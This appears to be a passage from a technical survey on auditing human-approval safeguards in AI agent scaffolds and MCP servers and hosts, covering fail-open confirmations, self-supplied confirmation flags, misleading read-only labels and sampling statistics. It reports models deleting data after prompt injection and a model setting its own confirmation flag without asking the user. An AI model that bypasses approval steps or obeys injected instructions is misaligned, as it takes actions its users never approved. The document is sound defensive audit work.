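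The auditor should count attempted harmful actions separately from executed ones. In three earlier test runs on Hossain and Mahmud's software, models read hostile web pages and executed none of the six harmful actions, but they had not attempted any, so the runs provided no evidence about the safeguard. The auditor should also save everything the scaffold displays or logs, to determine whether a failure was silent.

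The next step is to compare the scaffold's own records with ground truth. Toyoda and colleagues use a sensor in the operating system's kernel, the core program that handles access to files and network connections. They accept a denial in the control's log only if the kernel record contains no trace of the action. For a spending cap, the provider's bill is better evidence than the scaffold's estimate.

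Finally, the auditor should disclose the findings to the maintainers first, including the version, settings and harmless test they need to reproduce the failure and either fix it or explain why they consider the behavior correct. Yao and colleagues published their rates without naming the sampled servers whose tools proceed when they cannot ask the user. An audit could likewise withhold project names until the maintainers have had time to respond.

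### From counts to rates

Suppose a population consists of 200 popular projects, 20% of which have a safeguard that fails, and 1,800 others, where the figure is 50%. The overall rate is:

(200 × 20% + 1,800 × 50%) / 2,000 = 47%

An auditor who tests 100 projects from each group should find about 20 failures among the popular projects and 50 among the others. Pooling them gives 70 out of 200, or 35%, which is too low because popular projects make up half the sample but only a tenth of the population. Each popular project in the sample represents 2 projects in the population, and each of the others represents 18. Weighting the failures by these numbers gives (20 × 2 + 50 × 18) / 2,000, which is 47% again. In Yao and colleagues' sample, each of the less popular repositories represents about 22.

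The 47% is a share of projects, not of users. If the popular projects had 90% of the users, and if within each group a project's number of users were unrelated to whether its safeguards failed, only about 23% of users would be using a project with a failing safeguard.

Since runtime tests take time, a large audit might use a scanner to find likely failures in code. Its errors require a correction:

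true cases ≈ flagged cases × precision / recall

Multiplying the number of flagged projects by the scanner's precision removes the false alarms, and dividing by its recall adds the cases it missed. If a scanner for scaffolds matched the precision (0.915) and recall (0.652) of the banner detector that Dimova and colleagues used, and it flagged 300 projects, the estimate would be 300 × 0.915 / 0.652, or about 421.

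Precision is fairly easy to measure by checking the flagged cases. Hou and colleagues confirmed 68 of their scanner's 74 alerts, a precision of 91.9%. Precision doesn't measure how many failures the scanner missed. The 68 confirmed cases would imply 136 failures in total if recall were 50%, and 272 if it were 25%. Measuring recall requires searching the cases the scanner did not flag. Yao and colleagues had coders list every tool in 40 repositories and found that their extractor had flagged 54 of 319 destructive tools. When recall is that low, a small error in measuring it considerably changes the estimated total.

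A safeguard that passes every trial may still have a failure rate above zero. If the true rate is p, the chance of no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives a 95% upper bound of roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 60 trials without a failure, the upper bound is therefore about 5%.

The sample size n should include only trials in which the model attempted a forbidden action. Hossain and Mahmud recorded no forbidden changes in 167 cases with their safeguard on, but the models attempted one in only 65 of those cases. Dividing 3 by 167 gives an upper bound of 1.8% on the failure rate, whereas dividing by 65 gives 4.6%. The 4.6% bound also assumes that the trials were independent. If a rule always returns the same result for the same call, repeating that call 60 times amounts to one trial, so testing 60 different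 calls would be more useful.

When some trials fail, a confidence interval shows how precise the measured rate is. The usual textbook formula takes the observed rate, r, and adds and subtracts 1.96 × √(r(1 − r)/n). With no failures, this interval has zero width, as if the auditor knew the rate exactly. The Wilson interval avoids the problem by calculating the uncertainty from each possible true rate, p, instead of from the observed one. It contains every p that satisfies:

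|r − p| ≤ 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

Without protection, the main model in Hossain and Mahmud's study saved a forbidden setting on 25 of 72 requests, or 35% (95% Wilson interval: 25% to 46%). For zero failures in 60 trials, the interval is 0% to 6%. Its upper end is slightly above the 5% from the 3/n rule because a two-sided interval allows only 2.5% error on each side.

These formulas assume that trials are independent, but safeguards in the same project often share code and fail together. If each project contributes m trials and ρ is the correlation between trials in the same project, the effective number of trials is:

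n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Suppose an auditor runs 60 trials, five in each of 12 projects, and results within a project have a correlation of 0.5. The effective sample size is then 20, and if no trial fails, the upper bound on the failure rate is 15% rather than 5%. Repeating prompts also reduces the effective sample size. Hossain and Mahmud ran six differently worded requests six times each, and put their effective sample size closer to six than 36.

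Bootstrapping by project accounts for clustering without an estimate of ρ. A computer draws projects from the sample with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all, and keeps all the results from each project it draws. It recalculates the rate, repeats all this a few thousand times and takes the middle 95% of the rates as the interval. Yao and colleagues bootstrapped by repository.

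Different projects can also share a defect if they use the same framework, just as websites can if they use the same banner provider. Of the 68 failures that Hou and colleagues confirmed, 45 were in projects that use LangGraph or AutoGen. This may be partly because those frameworks are popular, but an audit should still report results by framework.

### Where the analogy breaks down

A model may attempt a forbidden action in one run and not in the next, whereas a crawler can click "Reject all" whenever it finds the button. To test the safeguard itself, an auditor can replace the model with a script. Khan's basic tests call no model at all, and Toyoda and colleagues replay the same actions in every run. Such tests show whether the safeguard constrains actions, but not how often a real agent would need it, which Khan studied in separate experiments with live models.

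Results from live models can depend on details that have little to do with the model. Khan measured how often models request an action that needs approval together with one that does not. Llama 3.3 70B almost never did this through one service but did in 8% of usable runs through another. Hossain and Mahmud's scaffold mistakenly placed the user's message after the tool calls made in response to it. As a result, 23 of 36 replies from one Claude model said that the change had been made before the user asked, compared with 4 of 36 from another. They discovered the fault only by logging what the scaffold sent to the model, so an audit with live models should also keep such a log.

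Configurations also multiply faster than they do for websites. Ten on/off settings allow 1,024 combinations, even before the auditor varies the model, the operating system or the connected tools. Default settings are the natural place to start, but about half of the mechanisms that Zhu and colleagues confirmed are off by default. Testing the defaults and then changing one setting at a time would take 11 configurations for the ten settings, but it would miss failures that appear only when two settings interact. The operating system can also matter. A kernel-level control that Toyoda and colleagues tested worked on one version of the Linux kernel and failed to load on two others.

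Consent researchers can use the GDPR as their standard, but the standard for a scaffold is often its own documentation. Khan derived four rules from the names and documentation of the controls, including that a rejected action never happens, and calls violations a "contract mismatch" rather than bugs. Khan also tested Temporal, an engine for running long workflows, and saw an action execute while a parallel branch waited for approval. Khan did not count this as a mismatch, because nothing in Temporal's documentation implies that waiting in one branch pauses the others.

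If an audit tests a scaffold only against its declared safeguards, a vendor can lower its failure rate by promising less, and a scaffold with no declared safeguards cannot fail. Auditors should therefore publish the number of declared safeguards next to the share that failed. They could also report two failure rates, one for explicit promises in the documentation and another for what a user would reasonably understand from a setting's name.

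## Source-code surveys of human confirmation

Either the host or the server can ask the user to confirm an MCP call, so Yao and colleagues studied both. They sampled tools from 1,000 server repositories, traced the code of 41 hosts, and worked out what happens when the two are combined.

### What servers do before a destructive action

The official MCP registry, a public directory of servers, listed 29,242 GitHub repositories. Yao and colleagues kept the 17,554 that were public, not archived, not copies of other repositories, and written in Python, TypeScript or JavaScript. They took the 200 with the most stars and 800 at random from the rest, and read the code without running it.

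A rule-based program, the extractor, found 16,711 tools in the sample. It flagged 1,995 as possibly destructive from signs such as the verb "delete" in a name or a description that calls the action permanent. The researchers set aside 100 tools that they had used to develop the extractor and drew 366 of the other 1,895 for close reading. They counted a tool as destructive if some call to it could irreversibly delete or overwrite data, send messages, move money or run arbitrary commands. They then sorted the destructive tools into five tiers by what the server does on the default path:

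| Tier | Server's behavior before a destructive action | Share of destructive tools (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| T0 | No confirmation and no destructive annotation | 70% (43–88) |
| T1 | A destructive annotation, but no confirmation | 20% (6.1–44) |
| T2 | A confirmation that the model can supply itself | 8.9% (4.4–16) |
| T3 | Asks the user if the host can relay the question, otherwise proceeds | 0.2% |
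| T4 | Refuses unless a person has answered | 0.5% |

Two language models from different companies, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon, independently labeled each tool. They agreed on whether a tool was destructive in 89% of cases (κ = 0.70) and on the tier in 95% (κ = 0.93). A third model, Claude Opus 5.5, read the code to settle disagreements, which left 269 destructive tools.

Two models can agree and both be wrong, so two people labeled 60 of the tools independently of the models. They assigned the same tier as the models to 58. They were sure whether the tool was destructive in 56 cases and agreed with the models in 51 of them. In the other five, the models had called an action destructive that the people considered reversible or harmless, such as renaming a project. Correcting for this error at the same rate across all the tools would reduce the number counted as destructive by about 12%.

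The researchers also gave the two labeling models cases with known answers. They changed the confirmation code or annotations of 20 tools in copies of real repositories, sometimes in a helper function far from the tool itself, and left four other tools unchanged. They wrote 30 artificial servers as well. Both models assigned every case to the right tier, which makes the tier labels more credible than agreement alone would.

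The extractor was less reliable because of its low recall, but the shares in the table are adjusted for the destructive tools it missed. In total, an estimated 90% of destructive tools have no server-side confirmation (95% interval: 82% to 95%). Leaving out any one of the repositories with missed tools gives a total between 87% and 91%. The split between T0 and T1 is much less certain, with wide intervals for both.

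The 90% covers tools with no declared confirmation, so it is not a rate of silent failure. T0 tools have no declaration at all, and T1 tools are declared only to be destructive, which is true. A confirmation can fail silently only in the other 10%, where the server's code contains one.

### Confirmations that the model can give itself

Among the flagged tools with any server-side confirmation, 93% can finish without an answer from a person (95% interval: 82% to 99%). Most of these are T2 tools. Typically, the server rejects a call unless it includes an argument such as "confirm: true", which the model writes itself.

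discord-mcp, a server for managing communities on the chat service Discord, has a carefully built confirmation check. According to its *Confirmation*, about 70 tools run only if the operator started the server with real execution enabled and the agent includes a confirmation argument in the call. Otherwise the server returns a preview of the action. The operator's switch fails closed, because only the exact word "false" turns previews off and a misspelled setting leaves them on. But the operator sets it only once, at startup. After that, the agent can ban a member by adding the argument, and the error message that accompanies each preview includes instructions for doing so. If the host supports elicitation, the server can ask a person to confirm instead.

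The documentation calls the argument the agent's own assertion, so a careful reader would not expect a human decision, but someone who sees only that destructive tools "require confirmation" might. A preview could still help by giving the model a chance to review what it is about to do, but models often skip it. In Yao and colleagues' tests, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash supplied the confirmation on its first call in 135 of 160 runs, before the server had requested it and without consulting the user. No harm followed because the user had asked for the deletion, but the flag did not prompt either the model or the user to reconsider.

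### Servers that ask the user and proceed anyway

Of the 1,000 repositories, 36 mention elicitation, and Yao and colleagues read all of them. They found 178 tools that ask before a destructive action, 168 of which do so by default. If the host cannot relay the question, those 168 tools behave as follows:

| Behavior when the host cannot relay the question | Tools |
|---|---|
| Accept a flag that the model can set | 100 |
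| Proceed without any confirmation | 30 |
| Refuse | 38 |

So 130 of the 168 (77%) can still run. This is the study's closest figure to a rate of silent failure, because in each case the code includes a step that asks the user and is on by default, but the action can take effect without it.

The 77% applies only to hosts that cannot relay the question, since all 168 tools ask on a host that can. Some hosts without elicitation show their own prompt, so the user still decides even though the server's safeguard has no effect. Yao and colleagues also did not count how many servers log a warning when they skip the question. The share that fails silently on these hosts could therefore be lower than 77%.

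The 168 tools come from only 19 repositories, and a server's tools often share their confirmation code. Thirteen of the 19 repositories (68%) have at least one tool that runs without a person. If the 19 were a random sample of servers that use elicitation, the 95% Wilson interval would be 46% to 85%. The most popular repositories are overrepresented, so this range is only a rough guide.

Some vendors document fail-open behavior themselves. Couchbase's *Elicitation / Confirmation for Tool Calls* describes a setting in the database company's MCP server that lists the tools requiring confirmation. Suppose an operator adds the tool that deletes a document and connects the server to LibreChat, a chat application that by default neither relays elicitation requests nor prompts before MCP calls:

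1. A user asks the agent to clean up some records, and the model calls the deletion tool with the wrong document's identifier.
2. LibreChat forwards the call without a prompt.
3. The server finds the tool on the confirmation list and would normally send the user a question.
4. LibreChat does not support elicitation, so the server deletes the document.

Couchbase says that in this situation the tool "executes without confirmation" and mentions no warning to the user. The outcome follows from Couchbase's documentation and Yao and colleagues' reading of LibreChat, but neither source reports testing Couchbase's tool with LibreChat.

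Even on a host that relays the question, the setting applies to tools rather than actions. Couchbase warns that if the model deletes documents with the server's general query tool, no confirmation appears unless that tool is also on the list.

Couchbase's list is empty by default, so this confirmation would count as absent under Yao and colleagues' rules. Ten of the 178 tools in their sample also request confirmation only if an operator enables it, and the 77% figure excludes them. Yet an operator who deliberately turned on a confirmation has more reason to rely on it than one who only installed a server.

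The software company Harness makes a broader promise in *Approvals and safety*, which begins with "Every write tool asks for your approval" and adds that the server stops an operation when it cannot get confirmation. The same page later says that on hosts that do not yet support elicitation, including Claude Desktop and Windsurf, the tools that create, update and execute proceed without a dialog, and only the deletion tool refuses. The opening promise is therefore false for three of the four write tools on those hosts, though blocking only the most dangerous operation is a defensible compromise because it keeps the server usable there.

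Server developers may also drop their own confirmation because they expect the host to prompt. According to the changelog of one MCP server in the plugin directory of the mapping program QGIS (2026), destructive tools "no longer prompt twice". Its developers turned the server's confirmation off by default after a user complained, though one setting restores it. They reason, as Yao and colleagues found in the project's notes, that hosts check destructive calls themselves. The change removes a duplicate prompt if the host does ask for confirmation, but otherwise it removes the only prompt the user would have seen.

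### What hosts do by default

The 41 hosts are popular open-source projects: 25 applications, such as coding agents and chat programs, and 16 SDKs. An AI coding agent traced the path of an ordinary MCP call through each host's source code, assuming a fresh interactive installation or, for an SDK, the minimal use in its documentation. A second agent from another vendor traced 20 of the hosts and found the same outcome for each.

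| Default for an ordinary MCP call | Applications | SDKs |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts the user | 7 | 0 |
| Decides from the tool's annotations | 1 | 0 |
| Lets a language model decide | 1 | 0 |
| No approval step | 16 | 16 |

VS Code, Gemini CLI and Zed are among the seven that prompt. Codex CLI skips the prompt for some tools whose own annotations mark them as safe. Qwen Code began as a copy of Gemini CLI, but its developers replaced the prompt with a language model that classifies each call.

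Three of the 16 applications without an approval step have narrower checks, but none covers an ordinary deletion on a server the user has added. LobeHub, for example, prompts for confirmation when a shell command is blacklisted or a path leads to a credential file. Someone who has seen it prompt before a risky command could easily assume that it also does so before deleting a record.

The destructive annotation made no difference on 39 of the 41 hosts. Some of these hosts prompt for confirmation with or without it, and the others don't prompt even when it is present. For the estimated 20% of destructive tools in tier T1, the annotation is the tool author's only safety measure, and it has no effect on most hosts.

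Of the 32 hosts with no approval step, six show elicitation requests to the user by default. On the other 26, a destructive call to a fail-open server runs without anyone approving it. Among the seven hosts that always prompt, only VS Code also shows elicitation requests. On the other six, a fail-closed server will refuse a deletion even after the user has approved it in the host's own dialog.

### Live checks of the source reading

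Reading code can miss a check elsewhere in the program, so Yao and colleagues also ran seven of the hosts. They connected each to a small test server with a tool that deletes notes and judged the outcome from the server's log. Of the server's three variants, one only annotated the tool as destructive, one used elicitation and failed closed, and one had a confirmation flag.

Four SDKs and the coding agent opencode deleted the note without a prompt when the tool had only an annotation. In the flag variant, the model set the flag. In the elicitation variant, fast-agent, one of the four SDKs, relayed the request as a form, and the note survived. The server refused the deletion on the other four hosts because those hosts did not support elicitation. Codex CLI and Crush, another coding agent, showed a dialog before any call reached the server, and cancelling it prevented the deletion. Codex CLI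 refused all three variants when it ran without a user present.

Every result except one matched the source reading. The opencode source code the researchers read supported elicitation, but the released version they ran did not yet. An auditor who reads the newest code can therefore wrongly conclude that users have this safeguard.

These runs are good evidence about the hosts but weaker evidence about servers, because the researchers ran none of the servers in their sample and their own elicitation server failed closed. The 77% figure therefore comes from reading code. A runtime test could connect one of the 130 tools to a host that doesn't support elicitation and check whether the tool's action takes effect.

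The researchers also tested prompt injection, in which text the agent reads contains an instruction that did not come from the user, in this case to delete another note. Four of the five low-cost models deleted the note in a combined 479 of 960 runs, and the fifth never did in 240. On the server with only an annotation, all 180 attempts succeeded. The confirmation flag stopped 45 of 344 attempts, or 13%. Deletions varied far more between models (0 to 215 of 240 runs) than between the four SDKs (105 to 126 of 240), as one would expect when the SDKs enforce nothing.

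### Combining tools with hosts

Yao and colleagues paired each of their 269 destructive tools with each host to estimate how often a person gets to approve a destructive call. If the host prompts for approval of the tool, the pair counts as approved. Otherwise the outcome depends on the server, which may prompt for approval, reject the call or run it.

The default settings enforce no human approval in 60.7% of the host-server pairs with the 25 applications, and in 74.9% of pairs with all 41 hosts. Servers contribute little to either result. With the applications, the host prompts the user in 31.9% of pairs, while the server asks the user in only 2.9% and refuses in 0.4%. The 60.7% is therefore mostly due to the 16 applications (64%) that have no approval step.

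The result depends heavily on which applications are in the sample. When the researchers added seven closed-source applications, including Claude Code, Claude Desktop and Cursor, the share fell from 60.7% to 47.5%. This drop implies that the seven prompt for nearly all destructive tools. The researchers had to rely on documentation for these products, so the lower figure assumes that the vendors' declarations are accurate. Each application also counts equally, regardless of how many people use it, so 60.7% is not the share of actual deletions that go unapproved.

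The pairs also allow a calculation of what would happen if hosts or servers changed their behavior. For the 25 applications:

| Change | Destructive pairs without approval | Destructive pairs refused | Harmless pairs where the user is asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.7% | 0.7% | 32.5% |
| All hosts relay elicitation | 56.7% | 0.0% | 35.2% |
| All hosts prompt unless a tool is marked read-only or non-destructive | 5.4% | 0.7% | 82.6% |
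| All destructive tools ask through elicitation and fail closed | 0.0% | 71.0% | 32.5% |

Universal support for elicitation would fix the Couchbase example but barely change the total, because so few tools use elicitation. Prompting by default would close most of the gap, but it would also prompt users in 82.6% of the pairs whose tool the extractor wrongly labels destructive. People who answer that many unnecessary prompts may stop reading them, though the study did not measure this.

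The 5.4% that would remain consists of destructive tools whose annotations mark them as safe. This figure is probably too low, since including the tools that the extractor missed raises it to at least 10.6% across all hosts. Skipping prompts based on annotations also requires caution, because under the Model Context Protocol, hosts are supposed to treat annotations as untrusted unless the server is trusted.

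Making every tool fail closed would eliminate unapproved deletions, but most agents could then delete very little. Yao and colleagues suggest that the protocol should let a host declare that it obtains human approval, which servers currently have no way to know. A server would then need to refuse only where nobody had been asked. This declaration would itself be another safeguard to verify, because someone would have to check that hosts making it do ask for approval.

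### A broader survey of applications

Majeed, Mahmoud and Nadi (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications*, studied many more hosts in less detail. They ran 46 GitHub searches, dropped repositories with fewer than ten stars, and used a language model to separate applications that connect to MCP servers from servers, SDKs and documentation. This left 1,723 applications. A program collected up to 20 relevant files from each, and another model searched them for controls on tool calls.

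Of the 1,714 applications that could be classified, 37.2% have a blocking approval step, so a tool does not run until the user responds. More of them (77.2%) have an allowed list, which lets users enable or disable servers or tools in advance. Enabled tools then run without further approval. Applications with neither make up 20.0%, and in these the model can call any tool at any time.

The 37.2% looks close to Yao and colleagues' result, in which 8 of 25 applications (32%) ask the user by default under fixed rules, but the two studies define approval differently. Majeed and colleagues looked for a blocking step anywhere in the code, whereas Yao and colleagues checked whether an ordinary call triggers one under default settings. An application whose approval option is off by default could therefore count as having a gate in the first study but not in the second.

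Two studies describe the desktop assistant 5ire differently. Majeed and colleagues cite it as an application that asks before each tool call and lets the user answer always, never or once. Yao and colleagues list it as having no approval step by default. The approval step may exist but be turned off in a new installation, or the developers may have changed it between the two studies. Running the program would quickly resolve the discrepancy.

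The samples also differ, since Yao and colleagues chose popular products while Majeed and colleagues included many small ones. Only 68.7% of the larger sample are assistants for end users, and 21.6% are tools for building and testing AI systems, where a developer may start each call by hand and have little use for confirmation.

In a check of 30 applications, 96.5% of the larger study's labels were correct. Its model recorded an approval step only when the selected files clearly showed one, so it could have missed some in other files. The researchers did not run the applications, so the 37.2% recorded as having an approval step may include some where the step does not block calls in practice.

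### Is approval the application author's job?

SDK maintainers can reasonably respond that all 16 SDKs lack a default approval step because they leave approval to application developers by design. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review*, for example, describes how a developer marks a tool as needing approval, the SDK pauses when the model calls it, and the application approves or rejects the call. An SDK has no user interface of its own for requesting approval, and some agents run where nobody is available to give it. The lack of a confirmation step is also not a silent failure if the maintainers never promised one.

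Of the 16 SDKs, seven have a dedicated approval option and five have a general hook that can run code before a call. With the other four, the author has to build the confirmation check from scratch.

In Majeed and colleagues' study, 62.8% of the applications have no blocking step, so many application authors evidently do not add one. This is only indirect evidence about SDKs, because the study did not record which agent SDK each application used, and some applications may have no destructive tools. Still, it suggests that applications often have no approval step when adding one is left to the author.

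Sample code may contribute to this. The example in OpenAI's guide pauses before cancelling an order, then loops through the pending calls and approves them all without asking anyone. It demonstrates the mechanism, and a developer is supposed to replace the loop with a real decision. A developer who copies it unchanged will have an application that declares an approval step but never consults a person.

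OpenAI's hosted service for connecting models to MCP servers shows that developer software can require approval by default. OpenAI says the service requests approval before sharing any data with a server. But the quickstart example sets approval to "never", on the grounds that it only searches public documentation, and a later example that reads a user's Google Calendar uses the same setting.

A developer who configures approval depends on the SDK to apply it. Agno's *Enforce human approval for MCP tool calls* (2026), a changelog entry from January, announces that the SDK's confirmation setting "now correctly applies" to MCP tools. The wording implies that developers could previously require confirmation for an MCP tool and not get it. Agno does not state how long this lasted or whether the SDK gave a warning. Yao and colleagues later classified Agno as an SDK with a dedicated option that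 is off by default, a category that does not show whether the option works.

The LangChain documentation describes a case in which a reviewer's rejection has no effect. Developers can attach a condition that decides which calls need approval, and the software evaluates it again after the reviewer responds. If the condition no longer holds, the call runs even if the reviewer rejected it. Suppose a developer requires approval only outside office hours, which begin at 9:00. The agent requests a deletion at 8:50, and the reviewer rejects it at 9:05. The condition is now false, so the deletion goes ahead. LangChain tells developers to write conditions that always give the same result for the same call. In its default mode, the software raises an error if the result changes for only some of the calls under review, but not if it changes for all of them.

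A user of OpenAI's hosted service reports a similar problem in a forum post titled *Response API*. The user supplied an empty list of tools exempt from approval, expecting every call to require approval, but the service stopped requesting it altogether. This single report is unconfirmed, but anyone with access to the service could test it with a harmless tool and an empty list.

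## Comparing what tools declare with what their code does

Some hosts decide whether to prompt the user by reading a tool's annotations, which the tool's author wrote. According to Yao and colleagues, VS Code prompts before most MCP calls but skips the prompt for tools marked read-only. Codex CLI skips it for tools marked read-only and non-destructive, and for tools marked non-destructive and as not reaching outside systems. If an author marks a deleting tool as read-only and non-destructive, both hosts' checks run as coded and let the deletion through without a prompt.

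A missing label can have the same effect on a host that prompts only for tools marked destructive. The protocol's worst-case defaults should prevent this, but hosts vary in how strictly they honor them, according to a post on the Model Context Protocol blog.

A census of the official registry shows how many tools carry such labels. It is harder to establish how often the labels are wrong, and most of the evidence comes from studies that compare tools' written descriptions with their code.

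### What 98,291 tools declare

The blog post pairs each of the four annotation fields with a decision that a host could base on it:

| Field | Question it answers | Value assumed if omitted | Possible use by a host |
|---|---|---|---|
| readOnlyHint | Does the tool leave its environment unchanged? | No | Skip the confirmation |
| destructiveHint | If it makes changes, can they be destructive rather than only additive? | Yes | Warn before the call |
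| idempotentHint | Is it safe to repeat the same call? | No | Retry after a failure |
| openWorldHint | Does it deal with outside systems? | Yes | Treat the output with suspicion |

In *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, Trofimov and Novikov (2026) recorded these fields for every tool they could reach over the network. Their snapshot of the registry from July 27, 2026 contained 18,688 servers. They excluded about half because those servers had no remote address and would have had to be installed and run. They asked the other 9,234 for their tool lists, and 4,838 returned at least one tool, for a total of 98,291 tools.

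A single publisher accounts for 44,227 of the tools (45.0%) and fills in all four fields on every one, so the results look quite different without it:

| Share of tools | All tools | Without the largest publisher |
|---|---|---|
| At least one field set | 74.0% | 52.8% |
| All four fields set | 61.7% | 30.3% |
| destructiveHint set | 65.8% | about 38% |
| destructiveHint set, and the tool is not marked read-only | 12.9% | 11.7% |
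| Marked as destructive | 3.1% | 3.2% |

The figure drops from 65.8% to 12.9% because destructiveHint has no meaning on a read-only tool, which by definition changes nothing. Most servers that set the field set it on tools where it cannot apply. The largest publisher inflates the 65.8% figure but has little effect on the 12.9% or the 3.1%.

The actual share of destructive tools is higher than 3.1%. In the 40 repositories whose tools Yao and colleagues listed in full, 319 of 1,519 tools (21%) were destructive. The samples and definitions differ, but many developers evidently leave the destructive label off. This omission does no harm on a host that follows the defaults, because the host prompts the user anyway.

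Labels that mark a tool as safe matter more, because they can remove a prompt. In the census, 9.8% of tools (12.9% minus 3.1%) may make changes but are marked non-destructive. Another 52.8% have destructiveHint set and are marked read-only. A host that trusted both labels could therefore skip the prompt for at least 62.6% of tools, or about 34.5% excluding the largest publisher.

Many of these labels may come from a template. One combination (read-only, non-destructive, safe to repeat, interacts with outside systems) covers 39.9% of all tools but only 7.3% of those not from the largest publisher. Other authors seem to distinguish between their tools, because 76.7% of servers that have several tools and set at least one field use more than one combination.

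The census leaves out servers that users install on their own machines. Afsar (2026), in *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, randomly sampled 400 of these that are distributed as npm (JavaScript) packages and tried to start each one once, without repairing it or supplying credentials. Only 195 ran. Of their 2,766 tools, 58.8% had no annotations. In the census, the share was 26.0%, or 47.2% with the largest publisher excluded. Every server with tools annotated either all of them (72 servers) or none (122).

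Neither study called a tool, so their figures describe declarations, not behavior. The percentages in the census would be the same whether all the read-only labels were correct or many were wrong.

### What descriptions leave out or promise

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, compared tools with their code. They looked at the text that a model sees when it chooses a tool: the name, the description and the list of inputs. A tool is inconsistent if its described functions differ from its implemented ones, or if running it has effects that the description does not disclose. With Φ for functions and Ψ for effects on the environment, the definition is:

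(Φ claimed ≠ Φ actual) or (Ψ actual ⊄ Ψ claimed)

The two halves treat omissions differently. A tool that promises a function and lacks it is inconsistent, whereas one that discloses an effect and never causes it is not. The researchers divide the mismatches into seven subtypes, which they illustrate with a tool for searching files:

| Subtype | Description | What the code does |
|---|---|---|
| Undeclared function | Search local files | Also searches cloud storage |
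| Overclaimed function | Search local and cloud files | Searches only local files |
| Misclaimed function | Search local files | Deletes the file |
| Ambiguous function | Process local files | Searches local files |
| Undeclared resource use | Search local files | Indexes the whole disk first |
| Undeclared change of state | Search local files | Changes the folder's permissions |
| Undeclared data flow | Search local files | Uploads the query to a remote server |

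Their detector, DCIChecker, first finds each tool in a server's source code. It collects the function that runs when the model calls the tool, follows calls to other functions in the project up to three levels deep, and lists sensitive operations such as network requests and file writes. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then receives the tool's description and this bundle of code in two separate queries, one asking whether they are consistent and the other whether they are inconsistent. If the two answers differ, even only on the subtype, Claude reviews both lines of reasoning in a third query and gives a verdict.

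The wording of the question strongly affected the results. On 400 real tools that people had labeled, asking only about consistency found 47% of the inconsistent ones. Asking only about inconsistency found all of them, but 21% of the tools it flagged were consistent. The full procedure had a precision of 96.0% and a recall of 97.5%.

That recall is too high for the whole population, because the researchers chose 200 tools that DCIChecker had flagged and 200 that it had passed. In the full data, it flagged 1,907 tools and passed 15,123. The labelers found 8 false alarms among the 200 flagged tools and 5 missed cases among the 200 others. At those rates, about 1,831 of the 1,907 alarms are real and about 378 of the passed tools are inconsistent, so the recall would be:

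1,831 / (1,831 + 378) ≈ 83%

The measured prevalence therefore needs correcting too. Shi and colleagues extracted 19,200 tools from 2,214 Python servers, and 17,030 of the tools had a description to check. They flagged 1,907 tools, which is 11.2% of those with a description and 9.9% of all the tools. Correcting for both kinds of error raises the 11.2% to about 13%, but the correction depends on only five missed cases, so anything from 12% to 16% is plausible.

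At least one tool was inconsistent on 775 servers (35%). The 183 servers with three or more inconsistent tools account for 60% of the cases.

Many of these inconsistencies have little to do with safeguards. The most common subtype, overclaiming (35.4% of cases), often means that a tool lacks an advertised feature. Undeclared side effects are the main subtype in 24.8% of cases, or about 473 tools (2.8% of those with a description). These cases are the most likely to mislead someone who uses the description to decide whether a call needs approval. The count omits tools that have undeclared side effects but whose main problem is something else.

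One tool that overclaims a safeguard submits orders to a cryptocurrency exchange. Its description reads "Submit an order to the MAX exchange", followed by a statement that a confirmation prompt requires the user's explicit approval. The code submits the order without asking. The developer may have expected the host to show the prompt, but the description does not include that condition. On a host without an approval step, the order would go through with no sign that the promised prompt had been skipped. Shi and colleagues did not run the tool, so this conclusion is based on reading its code.

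An earlier and larger study, *Don't believe everything you read* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026), would not have counted that case, because it looked for hidden behavior and ignored promised features that the code lacks. It examined 10,240 servers and measured how much of each server's functionality its documentation covers. On 1,393 servers (13.6%), less than 80% of the functionality matched the description. Shi and colleagues' 35% is higher partly because they count a server if even one tool is inconsistent, and partly because they include overclaiming and ambiguity.

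Li and colleagues also found a server, zerops-mcp, whose documentation describes read-only access to GitHub but whose code contains a function that modifies user information. Matches below 40% occurred only among servers with fewer than 10,000 GitHub stars, but 5 of the 19 more popular servers still matched only between 40% and 80%.

### A read-only label on a tool that writes a file

In another of Shi and colleagues' cases, a tool's description says that it sends a document to Unstructured, a document-processing service, and returns the text. The code also saves the processed content as a JSON file in a folder on the machine running the server. The study did not examine annotations, but if the developer had marked the tool read-only, as the description would suggest, this mismatch could affect a permission check.

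A user of VS Code asks the agent to summarize a confidential contract, and the model calls the tool. Because the tool is labeled read-only, VS Code forwards the call without asking the user to confirm it. The server sends the contract to Unstructured, writes the file and returns the text, which the model summarizes. The user gets a good summary but no sign that a second copy of the contract now exists. If VS Code logs the call, the entry will show an allowed call to a read-only tool, which is consistent with the information available to VS Code.

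The harm here is modest, but a tool that overwrote the original contract would also pass the check. An audit would catch either case only if it compared the server's files before and after the call.

Removing the label would make VS Code show the prompt again, but that might not help much. Someone who reads "returns the text content" has no reason to expect the tool to save a file and would probably approve the call. The description needs correcting along with the label.

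Developers may also disagree about what "read-only" means. Li and colleagues give the example of a tool that looks up a user's profile and updates the time of last access in the database. The update changes the tool's environment, yet many developers would call the tool read-only. Under the strictest reading, any tool that keeps a log could not be called read-only. Auditors would have to choose a definition before counting errors. One workable rule is to ignore a server's own logs and caches and count any other change that remains after the call. The saved contract would probably count under that rule, unless the server deleted it soon afterwards.

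### Whether metadata is a safeguard

A read-only label describes a tool but does not state that any limit, prompt or permission rule is in force, so it is not a declared safeguard on its own. The safeguard is the host's rule to prompt before calls that make changes, and the host uses the label as evidence when applying that rule. The exchange tool's description does declare a safeguard, because it promises a confirmation.

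The warning about untrusted servers in the Model Context Protocol specification supports this reading. Model Context Protocol's *Class ToolAnnotations*, the reference for the protocol's C# library, states more specifically that clients should never base decisions about tool use on annotations from untrusted servers. A host that skips a prompt because of such an annotation is therefore at fault even if the annotation is correct.

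The protocol's designers argued about this before they adopted annotations. Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, asked how a client could use a flag it cannot trust. Another participant, Basil Hosmer, wanted clients to ignore annotations from untrusted servers. The compromise lets each client set how much weight to give annotations. According to the blog post, most clients treat every server the user has installed as trusted. The specification's warning therefore has little effect in those clients.

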